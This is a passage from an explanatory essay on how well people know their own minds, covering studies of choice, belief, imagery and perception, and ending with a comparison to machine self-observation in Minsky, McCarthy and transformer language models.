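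The result is good evidence that choice blindness is not a fixed limit, but weaker evidence that people had discovered why they chose a face, because a person can detect the switch just by remembering what the chosen woman looked like. Spending longer on a choice may fix the face in memory, and close questioning may make people suspicious. To test whether guidance also improves explanations, researchers would need to influence the choice in a known way and see whether guided participants were better at identifying that influence.

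### Choosing a home

Many everyday choices involve weighing features that people know about, such as the size of a flat and the quality of its kitchen. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much weight they give each feature and how they combine the features into a decision.

Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. Her choice depends on how she uses these numbers.

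| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each score by its weight and add | 0.375 + 0.02 = 0.395 | 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405 | B |
| Use only the most important feature | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Give both features equal weight | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | B |
| Give each feature's full weight to the home that is better on it | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Researchers need a long series of choices to work out which feature weights and which method of deciding best fit a person. Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between imaginary homes, each described by nine features in a table. Other people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, everyone reported how much each feature had mattered and which methods they had used. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results,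 but only 40% of these people did so.

In two studies of choices between homes, the average correlations between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices were 0.80 and 0.86. For films, the average was 0.57. People were worse at describing their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% got it entirely right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But without people who relied on one feature, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

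The researchers then showed each of several hundred observers all the choices one person had made, and paid observers more for more accurate descriptions of that person's weights and method. These observers had far better evidence than the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who had only general questions to work from. They did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but the people who had made the choices did clearly better, even though they weren't paid for accuracy.

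This is the strongest evidence so far that people know something about how they choose which outsiders cannot work out from their behaviour. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may not come from introspection. Someone might have learned from past experience that she hates small homes, and rely on that theory when she reports how she chose. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at judging people demographically similar to themselves. These results make the explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The researchers suggest changing people's choices with subtle visual cues whose effects are hard to predict, then testing whether people can report the change.

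The findings are compatible with much of Nisbett and Wilson's work. In the home study, every important feature had its own labelled row, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers who judged stockings had no such instructions, and they missed an influence they would have thought absurd. A person might know that size matters to her three times as much as the kitchen and still not notice that she favours whichever home she sees last. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the homes and did not ask whether the order had influenced anyone.

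They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. The specialists had apparently become too pessimistic, at least about choices of this kind. But participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and how much insight they reported having on questionnaires did not predict how accurate they were.

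### From causes to beliefs and desires

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know why they hold an attitude, but not that they know what the attitude is. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people have no direct access even to their own beliefs, desires and decisions. He thinks we interpret ourselves with the same mental system we use to interpret others. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), published by the National Humanities Center, he says the main difference is that in our own case the system has extra evidence, such as inner speech and visual images.

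Suppose a woman about to leave the house says "umbrella" to herself and pictures the stand in the hall. According to Carruthers, she is directly aware of the word and the picture but not of any intention. Her interpreting system uses them, along with the grey sky and her hand on the door, to infer that she intends to take an umbrella. It does this so quickly that she seems to know her intention directly.

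The theory predicts that misleading evidence about oneself should produce mistakes about one's own attitudes. In 1980, Gary Wells and Richard Petty told students they were testing headphones and had some nod and others shake their heads while listening to an editorial. Those who nodded agreed with the editorial more than those who shook their heads. Carruthers can say that they took their own nodding as a sign of agreement. But nodding may have changed their opinion, in which case they reported it correctly.

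Another experiment suggests that people can forget an opinion they recently held. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on 30 issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, small groups of students who agreed about busing discussed it with another student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against them. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing.

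Nisbett and Wilson used this experiment to show that people can be unaware that their minds have changed. The experiment also suggests that people work out their past beliefs from their present ones. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik found something similar in young children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children who have just discovered that an experimenter tricked them are no better at reporting their own earlier false belief than at saying what someone else would falsely believe. But the students and children had to report beliefs they no longer held, so their mistakes may come from memory and do not show that they lacked direct access to those beliefs while they held them.

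A defender of direct access might concede that the brain makes unconscious inferences but say that self-knowledge is still direct for the person. Philosophers say the same of vision, since a person just sees a chair despite all the processing in the brain. Carruthers argues that this defense fails for self-knowledge, because people usually believe they know their own thoughts in a very different way than they know other people's. If the same interpreting process produces both kinds of knowledge, that belief is false, however direct self-knowledge feels.

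The strongest reply is that interpretation needs something to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even writers who stress how similar self-knowledge is to knowledge of others leave room for a more direct kind of self-knowledge. Gopnik allows that people can draw some conclusions about their minds while sitting still and silent, and Carruthers accepts that people can introspect inner speech and images. An observer cannot hear the woman say "umbrella" to herself, so some process in her must make that word available to her alone. The disagreement is over whether any such process also gives her access to her beliefs and intentions.

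Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in 2003 that the mind has a mechanism for monitoring its own beliefs, and that it could be very simple. It would take the belief that it is raining and produce the belief "I believe that it is raining", without studying behaviour or inner speech. Byrne's rule, by which a person moves from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining", would produce the same result without a monitor. On either account, people could often know what they believe without interpreting themselves and still be poor at explaining why they believe it.

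Ambiguous words are one difficulty for Carruthers. A man who says to himself "I must get to the bank" doesn't normally wonder whether he means the river or the place where he keeps his money, though someone who heard only the words might. Carruthers can reply that the man also knows where he is and what he was just thinking about, which would usually make the meaning clear. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would need cases in which the man's words, images, behaviour and surroundings all left his meaning ambiguous.

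The home study does not supply such cases, although its participants did better than observers who had seen all their choices. While choosing, they may have repeatedly said "too small" to themselves, and Carruthers counts that as the kind of extra evidence people have about themselves. The reports from Hurlburt's volunteers come closer, because some of the thoughts they described had no words or images to interpret. But a volunteer who reported wondering whether a friend would be driving could have inferred that thought from her situation, for example if she was waiting for a lift, and the interviews cannot rule that out.

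## How well people know their own present experience

Philosophers since Descartes have often treated knowledge of present experience as the safest kind of self-knowledge, and Nisbett, Wilson and Carruthers all exempted present sensations from their doubts about it. Yet the first psychologists who trained people to describe their experience could not agree on whether thinking requires images, and philosophers still argue about equally basic questions.

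### Thought without images

In 1901, Karl Marbe of the University of Würzburg had observers lift two weights, say which was heavier and describe what they had experienced. They reported sensations and images, but nothing they could identify as the judgment itself. Karl Bühler, who joined the group later, read his observers difficult questions and aphorisms, then asked what had gone through their minds as they answered. They often reported grasping the point with no picture or word in mind, and the group concluded that people can think without images. *Movement and Mental Imagery* notes that some psychologists who agreed were following James. He had described a feeling of "but", which also does not seem to consist of colours, sounds or smells.

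Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell University, believed that thoughts consist of sensations and images. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes* (1909), he described his own mind as a picture gallery. When he read about a stately heroine, he saw a tall figure whose only clear part was a hand holding up a grey skirt, and that hand was what "stately" meant to him. He followed an author's argument as a pattern of moving lines, dull red and rather angular. He said this pattern was itself his understanding of the argument.

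Titchener offered this description as an admission of his own bias, and he thought differences between minds might explain some old controversies. But he did not accept that the Würzburg observers had found a new kind of experience. When his students at Cornell ran similar experiments, their observers tended to find a faint image or a bodily sensation in states that others had called imageless.

The Cornell and Würzburg laboratories both used experienced observers, but they disagreed about what a good observer should report. Titchener (1912), in *The Schema of Introspection*, warned against the "stimulus error", in which an observer describes an object instead of her experience of it. Reporting what a thought was about was a similar mistake. He considered a description complete only when the observer had analysed her experience into its simplest elements, so one who said "I just knew what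 the sentence meant" should keep looking until she found a sensation. The Würzburg psychologists could reply that Cornell's training taught observers to find sensations. More training would only have made each group better at following its own rules.

Titchener's warning also meant that nobody could identify a bad observer by comparing her reports with what was in front of her. Some psychologists had complained that people who saw a row of letters for a fraction of a second reported letters that were not there. Titchener answered, correctly, that such a report could be wildly wrong about the letters and still describe the observer's experience accurately.

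Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that physicists who cannot repeat a result blame the apparatus, while psychologists blame the observer. They called her introspection poor if she could not distinguish enough degrees of clearness in her attention, or if one of her feelings seemed clear to her, because they held that feelings are never clear. Watson predicted that psychologists would still be arguing about such things in two hundred years unless they gave up introspection. He proposed that they study stimuli and responses instead, without mentioning consciousness. In *Image and Affection in Behavior* (1913), he acknowledged that mental images were a serious obstacle to this plan, since most psychologists believed that people think in them.

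The dispute gave psychologists a good reason to distrust descriptions of thinking. Watson wanted them to discard every other description of experience too, including some that observers in different laboratories had agreed on.

### Where observers agreed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several successes of introspection. Observers agreed that colours vary in three ways: hue, saturation (how vivid they are) and lightness. They also consistently reported the faintest stimulus they could detect and the smallest difference they could notice between two stimuli.

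The smallest difference in a stimulus that a person can notice tends to be a fixed fraction of the stimulus. If a woman can just tell a 102-gram weight from a 100-gram one, she will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. In symbols, Δ*I*/*I* = *k*, where *I* is the intensity of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the smallest noticeable change, and *k* is 0.02 in this example. In 1860, Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable step increases the felt intensity, *S*, by the same amount. It follows that *S* = *c* log(*I*/*I*₀), where *I*₀ is the faintest detectable stimulus and *c* is a constant. Going from 100 to 200 grams takes about 35 of the woman's steps, and so does going from 200 to 400, so each doubling should feel like an equal increase.

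Psychologists can test whether a person detects a 2% difference between two weights by seeing whether she picks the heavier one. They can't use this test to check Fechner's assumption that every just-noticeable difference feels equally large. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on how bright or loud things seemed, and got a curve with a different shape from Fechner's. The thresholds for noticing a difference are therefore better established than Fechner's formula for felt intensity.

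These successes may owe more to good eyes and hands than to introspection. "Did you experience a flash?" is nearly the same question as "Did the light flash?", and psychologists later came to prefer the second. Titchener admitted that observers matching colours could describe the papers instead of their sensations without much harm. A woman looking at a ripe tomato in good light can work out that she is experiencing red, but so can anyone else who sees the tomato and knows that her eyesight is normal.

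Better evidence comes from experiments in which people's reports change while the stimulus stays the same. When researchers show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people usually say they see only one at a time, switching every few seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which activity in some parts of the brain changed when the reports did. In other studies, researchers briefly showed a picture and then covered it with a pattern. People reported seeing the picture on some trials but not others, and parts of the visual system tended to be more active when they reported seeing it. Nobody could have predicted these reports from the stimulus alone, so people seem able to tell, at least roughly, what they are seeing and whether they are seeing it. Scientists still disagree about which brain activity belongs to the experience and which to reporting it.

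People can give conflicting reports even about whether they saw a light. In a 1993 study, Anthony Marcel asked people to signal that they had seen a light by blinking, pressing a button and saying "yes". On many trials, people blinked but did not press the button. In *The empirical case against introspection*, Peels (2016) replies that the change in light was so slight that disagreement is unsurprising. He adds that preparing to blink may affect how well a person sees the light, so that the method of reporting changes the experience. This would explain differences between people who blink and people who press a button, but it is less convincing when one person gives both answers about the same light.

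### Schwitzgebel's argument

Eric Schwitzgebel, who questioned Hurlburt's interviews, grants that it is hard to be wrong about an experience of bright red. But Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people often misjudge basic features of their experience even when they are calm and take their time. The argument has five steps:

1. If introspection is reliable, careful people should usually be right about the basic features of their present experience.
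2. When careful people describe what they see, picture, feel and think, they contradict one another, change their minds or don't know what to say.
3. They are not just using words differently, and their experiences do not differ enough for all of them to be right.
4. They reach these judgments in the same way that they reach other judgments about their experience.
5. Introspection is therefore unreliable.

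If two people give incompatible descriptions of the same kind of experience, at least one of them is mistaken, and Schwitzgebel does not have to show which. He also counts having no answer as a failure, just as a secretary who never gets round to the work is unreliable. He thinks people feel sure about their experience mainly because nobody ever corrects them.

### The corner of the eye

Most people looking at a desk will say that a fairly large part of it, perhaps a square foot, looks sharp all at once. From two feet away, a patch one foot wide takes up about 28 degrees of the visual field.

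The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a simple test with a pack of cards. A person takes a card without looking at it and fixes their eyes on a spot straight ahead. They hold the card at arm's length, far enough to one side that they cannot see it, then move it slowly inward while still looking at the spot. They note when they can first tell whether the card is red or black, when they can tell its suit, and when they can read its value.

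People who look straight ahead while moving a playing card in from the edge of their vision are usually surprised by how far they have to move it before they can identify it. They may still be unable to tell a jack from a queen when the card is almost in front of them. The eye picks up fine detail only in a central area one or two degrees wide, roughly the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

The test measures what people can identify, but their experience might be richer. The brain could fill in the rest of the desk from memory, for example. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a second exercise, in which you let your eyes wander over the cover of a book while thinking about how the parts you are not looking at appear. Most people he has talked to conclude that only a small, shifting area is clear, and that they were wrong before. He suspects they were misled because they glanced at the stapler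 whenever they wondered whether it looked clear. A child who keeps opening the refrigerator could similarly conclude that the light inside is always on.

Schwitzgebel could be mistaken, and the whole desk may really look sharp. In that case, the people he persuaded are now wrong about their own experience, after even more reflection.

Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, thinks this case is weaker evidence against introspection than it seems. During the card test, people correctly say that the card looks indistinct. Their mistake is a general belief about their vision, built up from many glances, and we know it is a mistake only because we trust what they say during the test. This is a good defence of the judgments people make while attending to the card. However, the people who said that a square foot of desk looked sharp also thought they were describing their experience at that moment.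 If they could not tell that they were reporting a general belief, a researcher listening could not have told either.

### Pictures, moods and thoughts

Schwitzgebel has also asked people to picture the front of their house and answer questions about the image. Does the chimney stay clear when they attend to the door? If the image fades toward the edges, do the colours go before the shapes? Did the door have a colour before they wondered what colour it was? Many people find these questions surprisingly hard. The last may be impossible to answer by examining the image, because wondering about the colour could add it.

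In a reply that Bayne discusses, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggests that someone who pictures her house for no particular purpose may imagine walking up to it, then selling it, then repairing the roof. Her image changes each time, so she could give different answers about it on different occasions and be right every time. This is plausible, and it explains why imagery is hard to describe. But Bayne considers questions about imagery among the most serious challenges to introspection, and suspects that some disagreements about the richness of mental images come from real mistakes.

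People may also borrow their answers from familiar media. In surveys from the 1930s to the 1950s, when most films were in black and white, few people said they dreamed in colour. After the 1960s, most said they did. Schwitzgebel doubts that dreams themselves changed that much. Peels objects that people were reporting dreams from memory, so the surveys do not test introspection of a present experience. Still, Schwitzgebel thinks photographs may mislead people about their present vision in a similar way, since a photograph can be sharp from edge to edge.

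Other people sometimes seem to recognize a person's emotions better than the person does. Schwitzgebel's wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He thinks about it and sincerely denies it, but usually turns out to be wrong. He may be angry at such moments without feeling it, in which case he has described his experience correctly. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such mistake.

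He also asks whether joy always feels the same, and whether people feel it in the head or the chest. Bayne suggests that such questions can be hard because our words for emotions don't match the feelings. If boredom, anxiety and irritation overlap, someone who can't say which she feels may still be introspecting well. That would defend the introspection of people who hesitate, but not of those who answer confidently.

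In 2002, a group of professional philosophers at a summer seminar in California spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own. Everyone accepted that people often have images, inner speech or emotions while they think. They disagreed about whether there is anything more, such as a distinctive experience of thinking about the Prince of Wales that remains once any pictures or words are set aside. At the end of the week, 17 participants said there is, and eight said there is not. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, only he and Spener said they did not know.

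Bayne thinks this may be mostly a dispute about words. One side may use "conscious experience" only for things that resemble sensations, while the other uses it more broadly. That could well explain the vote in California. It is a less convincing explanation of the disagreement between Würzburg and Cornell, because the Cornell observers reported particular images and bodily sensations in states where the Würzburg observers had found none.

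### Easy and hard cases

Defenders of introspection often use pain and bright colours as examples, and Schwitzgebel objects that this biases the argument in introspection's favour. Bayne replies that Schwitzgebel biases it too, by generalising from the hard cases. If a mismatch between people's reports and their performance is evidence against introspection, then a match should be evidence for it, and people's descriptions of what they see usually fit what they can do. To know how far to trust other reports, we would need to know what makes some experiences harder to describe than others.

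Bayne and Spener have proposed a partial explanation. A woman who judges that she is having an experience of a red tomato is normally also ready to judge that a red tomato is in front of her. They call her judgment about the experience "scaffolded", because the judgment about the tomato supports it. If she only imagines the tomato, her judgment about the experience has no such support, and they call it "freestanding". Bayne suggests that people are more reliable when two sources of information agree. This would explain why psychologists made progress with colours and thresholds but not with imagery and thought.

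The idea does not fit headaches, which are not experiences of anything a person could point to, yet people seem to know very well when they have one. People may also rely too much on what they know about the outside world when they describe their experience. Schwitzgebel knows that his burrito contains cheese, and suspects that he partly infers from this that it tastes "cheesy". If so, his description could be accurate even though he had paid little attention to the taste. To find out how much people learn by introspection, researchers would have to study cases in which people cannot infer their experience from what they know about the outside world, such as the alternating face and house.

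The philosopher Declan Smithies defends introspection in another way in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people often make mistakes about their experience, but thinks these differ from mistakes about the world. A straight stick looks bent in water, so a person's eyes can give her a good reason to believe something false. But Smithies holds that her reason for believing she feels cold is the feeling of cold itself, which cannot mislead her because she has it only when the belief is true. In a variant of Albritton's story, a victim threatened with a hot poker is touched with an ice cube and believes he feels heat. On Smithies's view, the victim's experience gave him reason to believe he felt cold, and he failed to respond to it.

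This distinction matters to philosophers who want to base all knowledge on experience, but it does not make the victim's report any more accurate. He cannot tell that he has ignored his own evidence, and neither can a doctor who hears him cry out.

### Judgments that contain the experience

Some philosophers still hold that a judgment cannot be wrong if it contains what it describes, like the thought that one is thinking of a pink elephant. David Chalmers and others defend this claim for sensations such as redness.

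Schwitzgebel accepts that some thoughts, such as "I am thinking of an elephant", guarantee their own truth, but he thinks this has nothing to do with introspection. Someone who uses two flags to signal "I am holding two flags" is also always right. The thought about the elephant would be true even if a stroke had caused it. It also doesn't specify whether the thinker pictures an elephant, hears the words or does neither, and people disagree about exactly these things.

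He then imagines a neurosurgeon who makes a patient believe she is experiencing red while preventing the experience. A defender of infallibility can reply that the patient's belief contains no redness, so it is not the kind of judgment they claim is infallible. But the patient may be unable to tell which kind of judgment she is making, in which case the infallibility of one kind does not help her.

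People can be unsure how things appear to them, even though it can seem impossible to be wrong about this. Schwitzgebel points out that "appears" has two meanings. A voter who says "It appears that the Democrats will lose" is giving an opinion about an election. Someone who says one line in a drawing appears longer than another may be describing how it looks, even if she knows the lines are equal. People can easily be unsure about appearances in this second sense. After hearing that an illusion makes the upright arm of a cross look longer, people who look at a cross with equal arms may hesitate, change their minds or talk themselves into seeing a difference.

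### Checking whether experiences differ

Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that people generally contradict one another about their experiences because those experiences really are different. People's feet vary, but they all have skin on the outside and bones on the inside. Similarly, it would be strange if some people saw 100 degrees of their surroundings clearly and others saw only two, even though their eyes were alike and they did equally well on vision tests. Bayne has the same doubt about the dispute over thinking, because the two sides do not seem to think or behave differently.

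People might also disagree because introspection changes their experiences in different ways, even if those experiences were alike beforehand. Schwitzgebel objects that people who changed their minds about the desk would then have been right both times but failed to notice their experience change. People also disagree when describing an experience that has just ended, which introspection can no longer change. Even if the suggestion were correct, introspection would be a poor guide to what people experience when they aren't introspecting.

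He allows that real differences would be more believable if they went along with differences in people's bodies or abilities. Researchers have since found such differences in people with aphantasia, who say they have no visual images. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson asked people to imagine a coloured pattern, then showed that pattern to one eye and a different one to the other. Most people were more likely to see the pattern they had imagined, but people with aphantasia were not. In a 2022 study by Lachlan Kay, Pearson and colleagues, people's pupils narrowed more when they imagined bright shapes than dark ones, much as they would for real shapes. The researchers found no such difference in people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to shapes on a screen.

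These groups were small, but the results support people who say they lack images. Their pupils respond differently, which would need another explanation if they had ordinary images and merely described them badly. So Titchener may have been partly right that some arguments about imagery come from differences between minds. That would not settle whether the Würzburg observers had faint images they missed.

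Finer differences in mental imagery are harder to confirm. Schwitzgebel (2016) points to the poor correlation between people's descriptions of their imagery and their performance on tasks that imagery ought to help with, such as mentally rotating an object. Some people may overrate how vivid their images are. But others may be able to do these tasks without images, or may mean something different by "vivid". The correlation could therefore be poor even if everyone described their images accurately.

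Brain scans have not settled whether people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, are right about their own experience. In 2025, Shuai Chang, Pearson and colleagues reported that they could use activity in the visual cortex to tell which pattern these people were trying to imagine. They may have had faint images that they failed to notice, or their brains may have represented the patterns without producing any experience, in which case they were right to say they saw nothing. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know which brain activity produces a conscious image, and most of what they know about that comes from asking people what they experience.

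## Which human limits would also hold for a machine

A brain keeps no full record of what it does, so psychologists mostly depend on what people remember and can put into words. A computer can keep one, so many failures of introspection may come from the way human brains happen to work. Most of the failures described so far have one of five causes. Observing a thought takes attention that the thought needs. Traces of the thought fade within seconds. Most of what the brain does has no route to speech, as when the speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no information about the snow. People have few exact words for inner states. And when they don't know why they did something, they explain it with a theory.

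The table compares three systems: an ordinary program that records every step, a language model, and a system that someone can pause so that a copy of it can examine its state. The entries for the language model are mostly inferences from its design.

| Cause of failure in people | Program that records every step | Language model | Paused system and its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing competes with thinking | Recording costs time but rarely changes the result | Partly | No, because the original is not running |
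| Traces fade | Not while storage lasts | Stored results don't fade, but they are incomplete | No |
| Most processing has no route to speech | Only if nobody has written a routine to report it | Probably true of much of it | Yes, unless the copy can interpret what it finds |
| Words for inner states are poor | No, because programmers can name each step | Yes, because its words come from people | Yes, if the copy uses human words |
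| Theory fills the gaps | Not if it reports only what it recorded | Yes | Yes, and the copy has the same theories |

No finite system can keep a complete running record of its own states, so this limit also applies to all three. But people's reports fail long before they reach it.

### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that intelligent machines would be as confused about their own minds as people are. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought that engineers could give machines better self-knowledge than people have.

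Minsky argued in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that people answer questions about themselves by consulting a model, which is anything they can use to answer questions about something else. A woman who wonders whether she will fit through a gap consults a model of her body. If someone asks what kind of thing she is, she has to describe her model of herself, which requires a second model that represents the first. Minsky believed that the first model has two loosely connected parts, one for physical matters such as weight and shape and one for goals and meanings, because they help with different everyday problems. The second model represents this division, so the woman says that she has a body and a mind. Her answer correctly describes how she represents herself, but that may be a poor guide to what she is.

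This argument does not depend on neurons. A robot that had to carry boxes and work out what people wanted might do better with two rough models than with one exact model. Minsky expected such machines to be as stubborn as people in their opinions about mind, matter and free will, and he thought the strength of those opinions would show only how the machines represented themselves.

He was more hopeful about particular thoughts. He wrote that no machine can analyse each step as it takes it, because the analysis would itself consist of steps that needed analysing, and the machine would never get past the first one. But he saw no logical obstacle to a machine examining every detail of an earlier state, if it had enough memory to record one. Mill proposed the same remedy for Comte's problem, but he relied on human memory, which is imperfect.

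Minsky also suggested why skilled thinking is so hard to report. A beginner at the piano looks up the rule for each note, so she can examine the next step before she takes it. With practice she builds a special mechanism that plays the notes without consulting the rules, and she can no longer examine each step first. Programmers face the same choice between a program that decodes its instructions as it runs and a faster one translated into machine code beforehand. Any system, human or machine, that gains speed by skipping explicit steps will have fewer steps to report.

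In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky blamed much of the trouble with introspection on short-term memory. He argued in the section *Momentary Mental State* that solving a hard problem uses the same memory a person needs to record how she solved it, so she is least aware of her thinking when it is most difficult. If she tries to inspect her latest thoughts, she also changes the memories she is inspecting. Both problems depend on how much memory a system has and whether its parts must share it, and an engineer can change these things.

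In the section *B-Brains*, Minsky imagined dividing a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, whose only world is the A-brain. The B-brain could notice that the A-brain was repeating itself and make it stop, even with no idea what the A-brain was trying to do. But if the A-brain were adding up a long column of numbers, the B-brain might mistake this for a pointless loop and interfere. Minsky thought boredom might come from something like this. He also warned that the whole system could become unstable if the two parts watched each other too closely.

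A separate observer would not have to take capacity from the thinking. However, the B-brain would have to learn what the A-brain's signals meant, and Minsky's example shows how it could misread them. "Frozen Reflection", the next section of his book, compares memories to a scientist's records, which keep a phenomenon unchanged for as long as she needs to study it. Minsky doubted that a brain could ever have room for a full record of its own activity. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he called it a myth that minds can directly perceive their own operations.

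McCarthy treated self-observation as something to design. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he wrote that robots would need many features of human consciousness but not all of them, and that some abilities people lack had already proved useful in limited settings. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), he listed things a robot should be able to observe, including its goals, its intentions and how it arrived at its beliefs. He wrote that it should also keep a journal of its past beliefs and actions. A robot with such a journal would not have misremembered its original opinions, as the students did after changing their minds about busing.

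In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), McCarthy added that a robot should keep a pedigree for each belief. If it believes that a shop is closed because a neighbour said so, and then learns that the neighbour meant a different shop, it can find and reconsider every belief that depended on the remark. McCarthy also pointed out that a program may follow a list of goals without being able to form any statement about it. To form one, it needs the list to be "observable and not merely obeyable". Shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings were similarly unable to observe what guided their choice.

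In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) thought machines could do better than people because a designer can let a program read every part of its own state. He considered many aspects of human self-awareness to be bugs. He also wanted a machine to know the limits of its awareness. For example, it should know that it will notice a low battery, or that it might miss one because a sensor is broken. People often lack this knowledge. In one experiment, most participants who had missed every switched photograph said they would have noticed the switches.

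A robot can easily establish that it knows a telephone number, but establishing that it does not know one is harder, because it must show that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the robot would also be showing that its beliefs are consistent. Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution was to let the robot conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them.

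McCarthy (1995) acknowledged that programs with much introspective knowledge did not yet exist. Simple forms of it are common, however. The computer scientist Bryson (2009) points out that a programmer can set up a program to report exactly which instruction it is carrying out and with what values. Recording this information slows the program down, and programmers know of faults that vanish when they do this. But a program that does not depend on timing will normally give the same answer with recording on or off.

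McCarthy's optimism depended on his ideal robot storing its beliefs as sentences in a logical language, so that a person could understand each recorded step. A program that chooses a home by multiplying scores by weights can likewise report that size mattered most. But a neural network with 100 billion adjustable settings may perform about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, none of them labeled. Even a complete record of that arithmetic would not explain why the network chose one word over another.

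### What a language model can read of its own past

Suppose someone asks a language model for the price of three $19 meals, and it answers "57". The person then asks how it worked that out. Most language models are transformers, a design that limits what the model could use to answer the second question.

While a language model processes a token, information moves only upward through its layers. Real models have dozens of layers, but suppose one has four. If layer 3 computes that the answer should end in 7, layers 1 and 2 have already finished with that token and cannot use the result. Layer 4 can use it, and could also pass on some information about how the lower layers reached it, but only in the same limited list of numbers it needs for choosing the next token. Self-observation could therefore compete with thinking for capacity in a model too, though nobody can tell from the design alone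 how much.

Each layer also stores some results for later tokens. When the model reaches a later token, a mechanism called attention sets how much weight to give the values that the layer stored for each earlier one. If the weights are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ and the stored values are *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, the layer receives *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ. The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average. If a layer gives equal weight to stored values of 2 and 6, it receives 4, the same as it would from 3 and 5. Real values are long lists of numbers, and a layer combines them in many different ways at once, so it loses much less than this example suggests, but it still receives weighted averages instead of the complete record.

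The values that a layer stores come from what the layers below it produced. This determines how much of its earlier work the model can reach:

| Layer that produced a result at an earlier token | Layers that can read it at a later token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | None |

If a result first appears near the top of the network, few layers remain that can interpret it later. The top layer's output is used only to compute the probabilities for the next token, and the software then passes on only the token it selects. Suppose the model gave "57" a probability of 55% and "67" a probability of 40%. When it later explains its answer, it has the token "57" but cannot look up those two probabilities. Lower layers may have stored some sign that the choice was close, which the model could use instead.

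This resembles the retrospection Mill recommended, because the model does the sum first and can draw on traces of it afterward. But the model's traces don't fade, and looking at them doesn't change them, because the calculations for an earlier token never depend on later ones. In the experiments with faint stripes, the late signal may have changed what people experienced, whereas a later question can change only what a model writes about its stored results. Even if the software deletes those results, it can rebuild them almost exactly by running the model on the same text.

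The model can still lose access to its past in other ways. Some designs let certain layers read only the most recent tokens. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, and some companies' software has removed this reasoning before the user's next question. The model can then only guess what it wrote or infer it from the answer.

All of this concerns what a transformer could do. A model learns to use its stored results because they help it predict text, and it might never learn to use them to describe itself. Only tests of actual models can show whether any have learned to do so.

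### Where the comparison with a spinning top fails

If the model has finished its sum before anyone asks about it, the question comes too late to affect the sum or change the traces it left. James's comparisons of introspection to seizing a spinning top, turning up the gas to see the darkness, and catching a snowflake therefore fail. A model that describes the traces wrongly has misread them or failed to read them, but it has not destroyed them.

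Software can also copy a model's stored results and continue from them twice, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts. One copy carries on with the task while the other answers a question about it. If the software makes the same random choices when it picks tokens, the first copy shows what the model would have done if nobody had asked.

The comparison with the top works better when a model has to describe its thinking while it is still thinking. If the model writes "I am rounding up" halfway through a calculation, that remark becomes part of the input for the rest of the calculation. The remark may help the calculation, disrupt it, or commit the model to a method it would otherwise have dropped.

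Putting a problem into words can make a model do worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues gave models tasks that people tend to do worse when they deliberate or describe what they see. In one, a model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in words before it answers, was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. These were different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-4o also did worse when told to reason first. Models that reasoned in words were also worse at matching faces, much like the people who described the bank robber.

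Results differed on three other tasks that deliberation makes harder for people. In one, choosing an apartment from a long list of features, reasoning tended to help the models. People may do badly at this because they can't keep all the features in mind while they deliberate, whereas a model can reread the list. The harm from deliberation therefore seems to depend partly on limits of human memory that models don't share.
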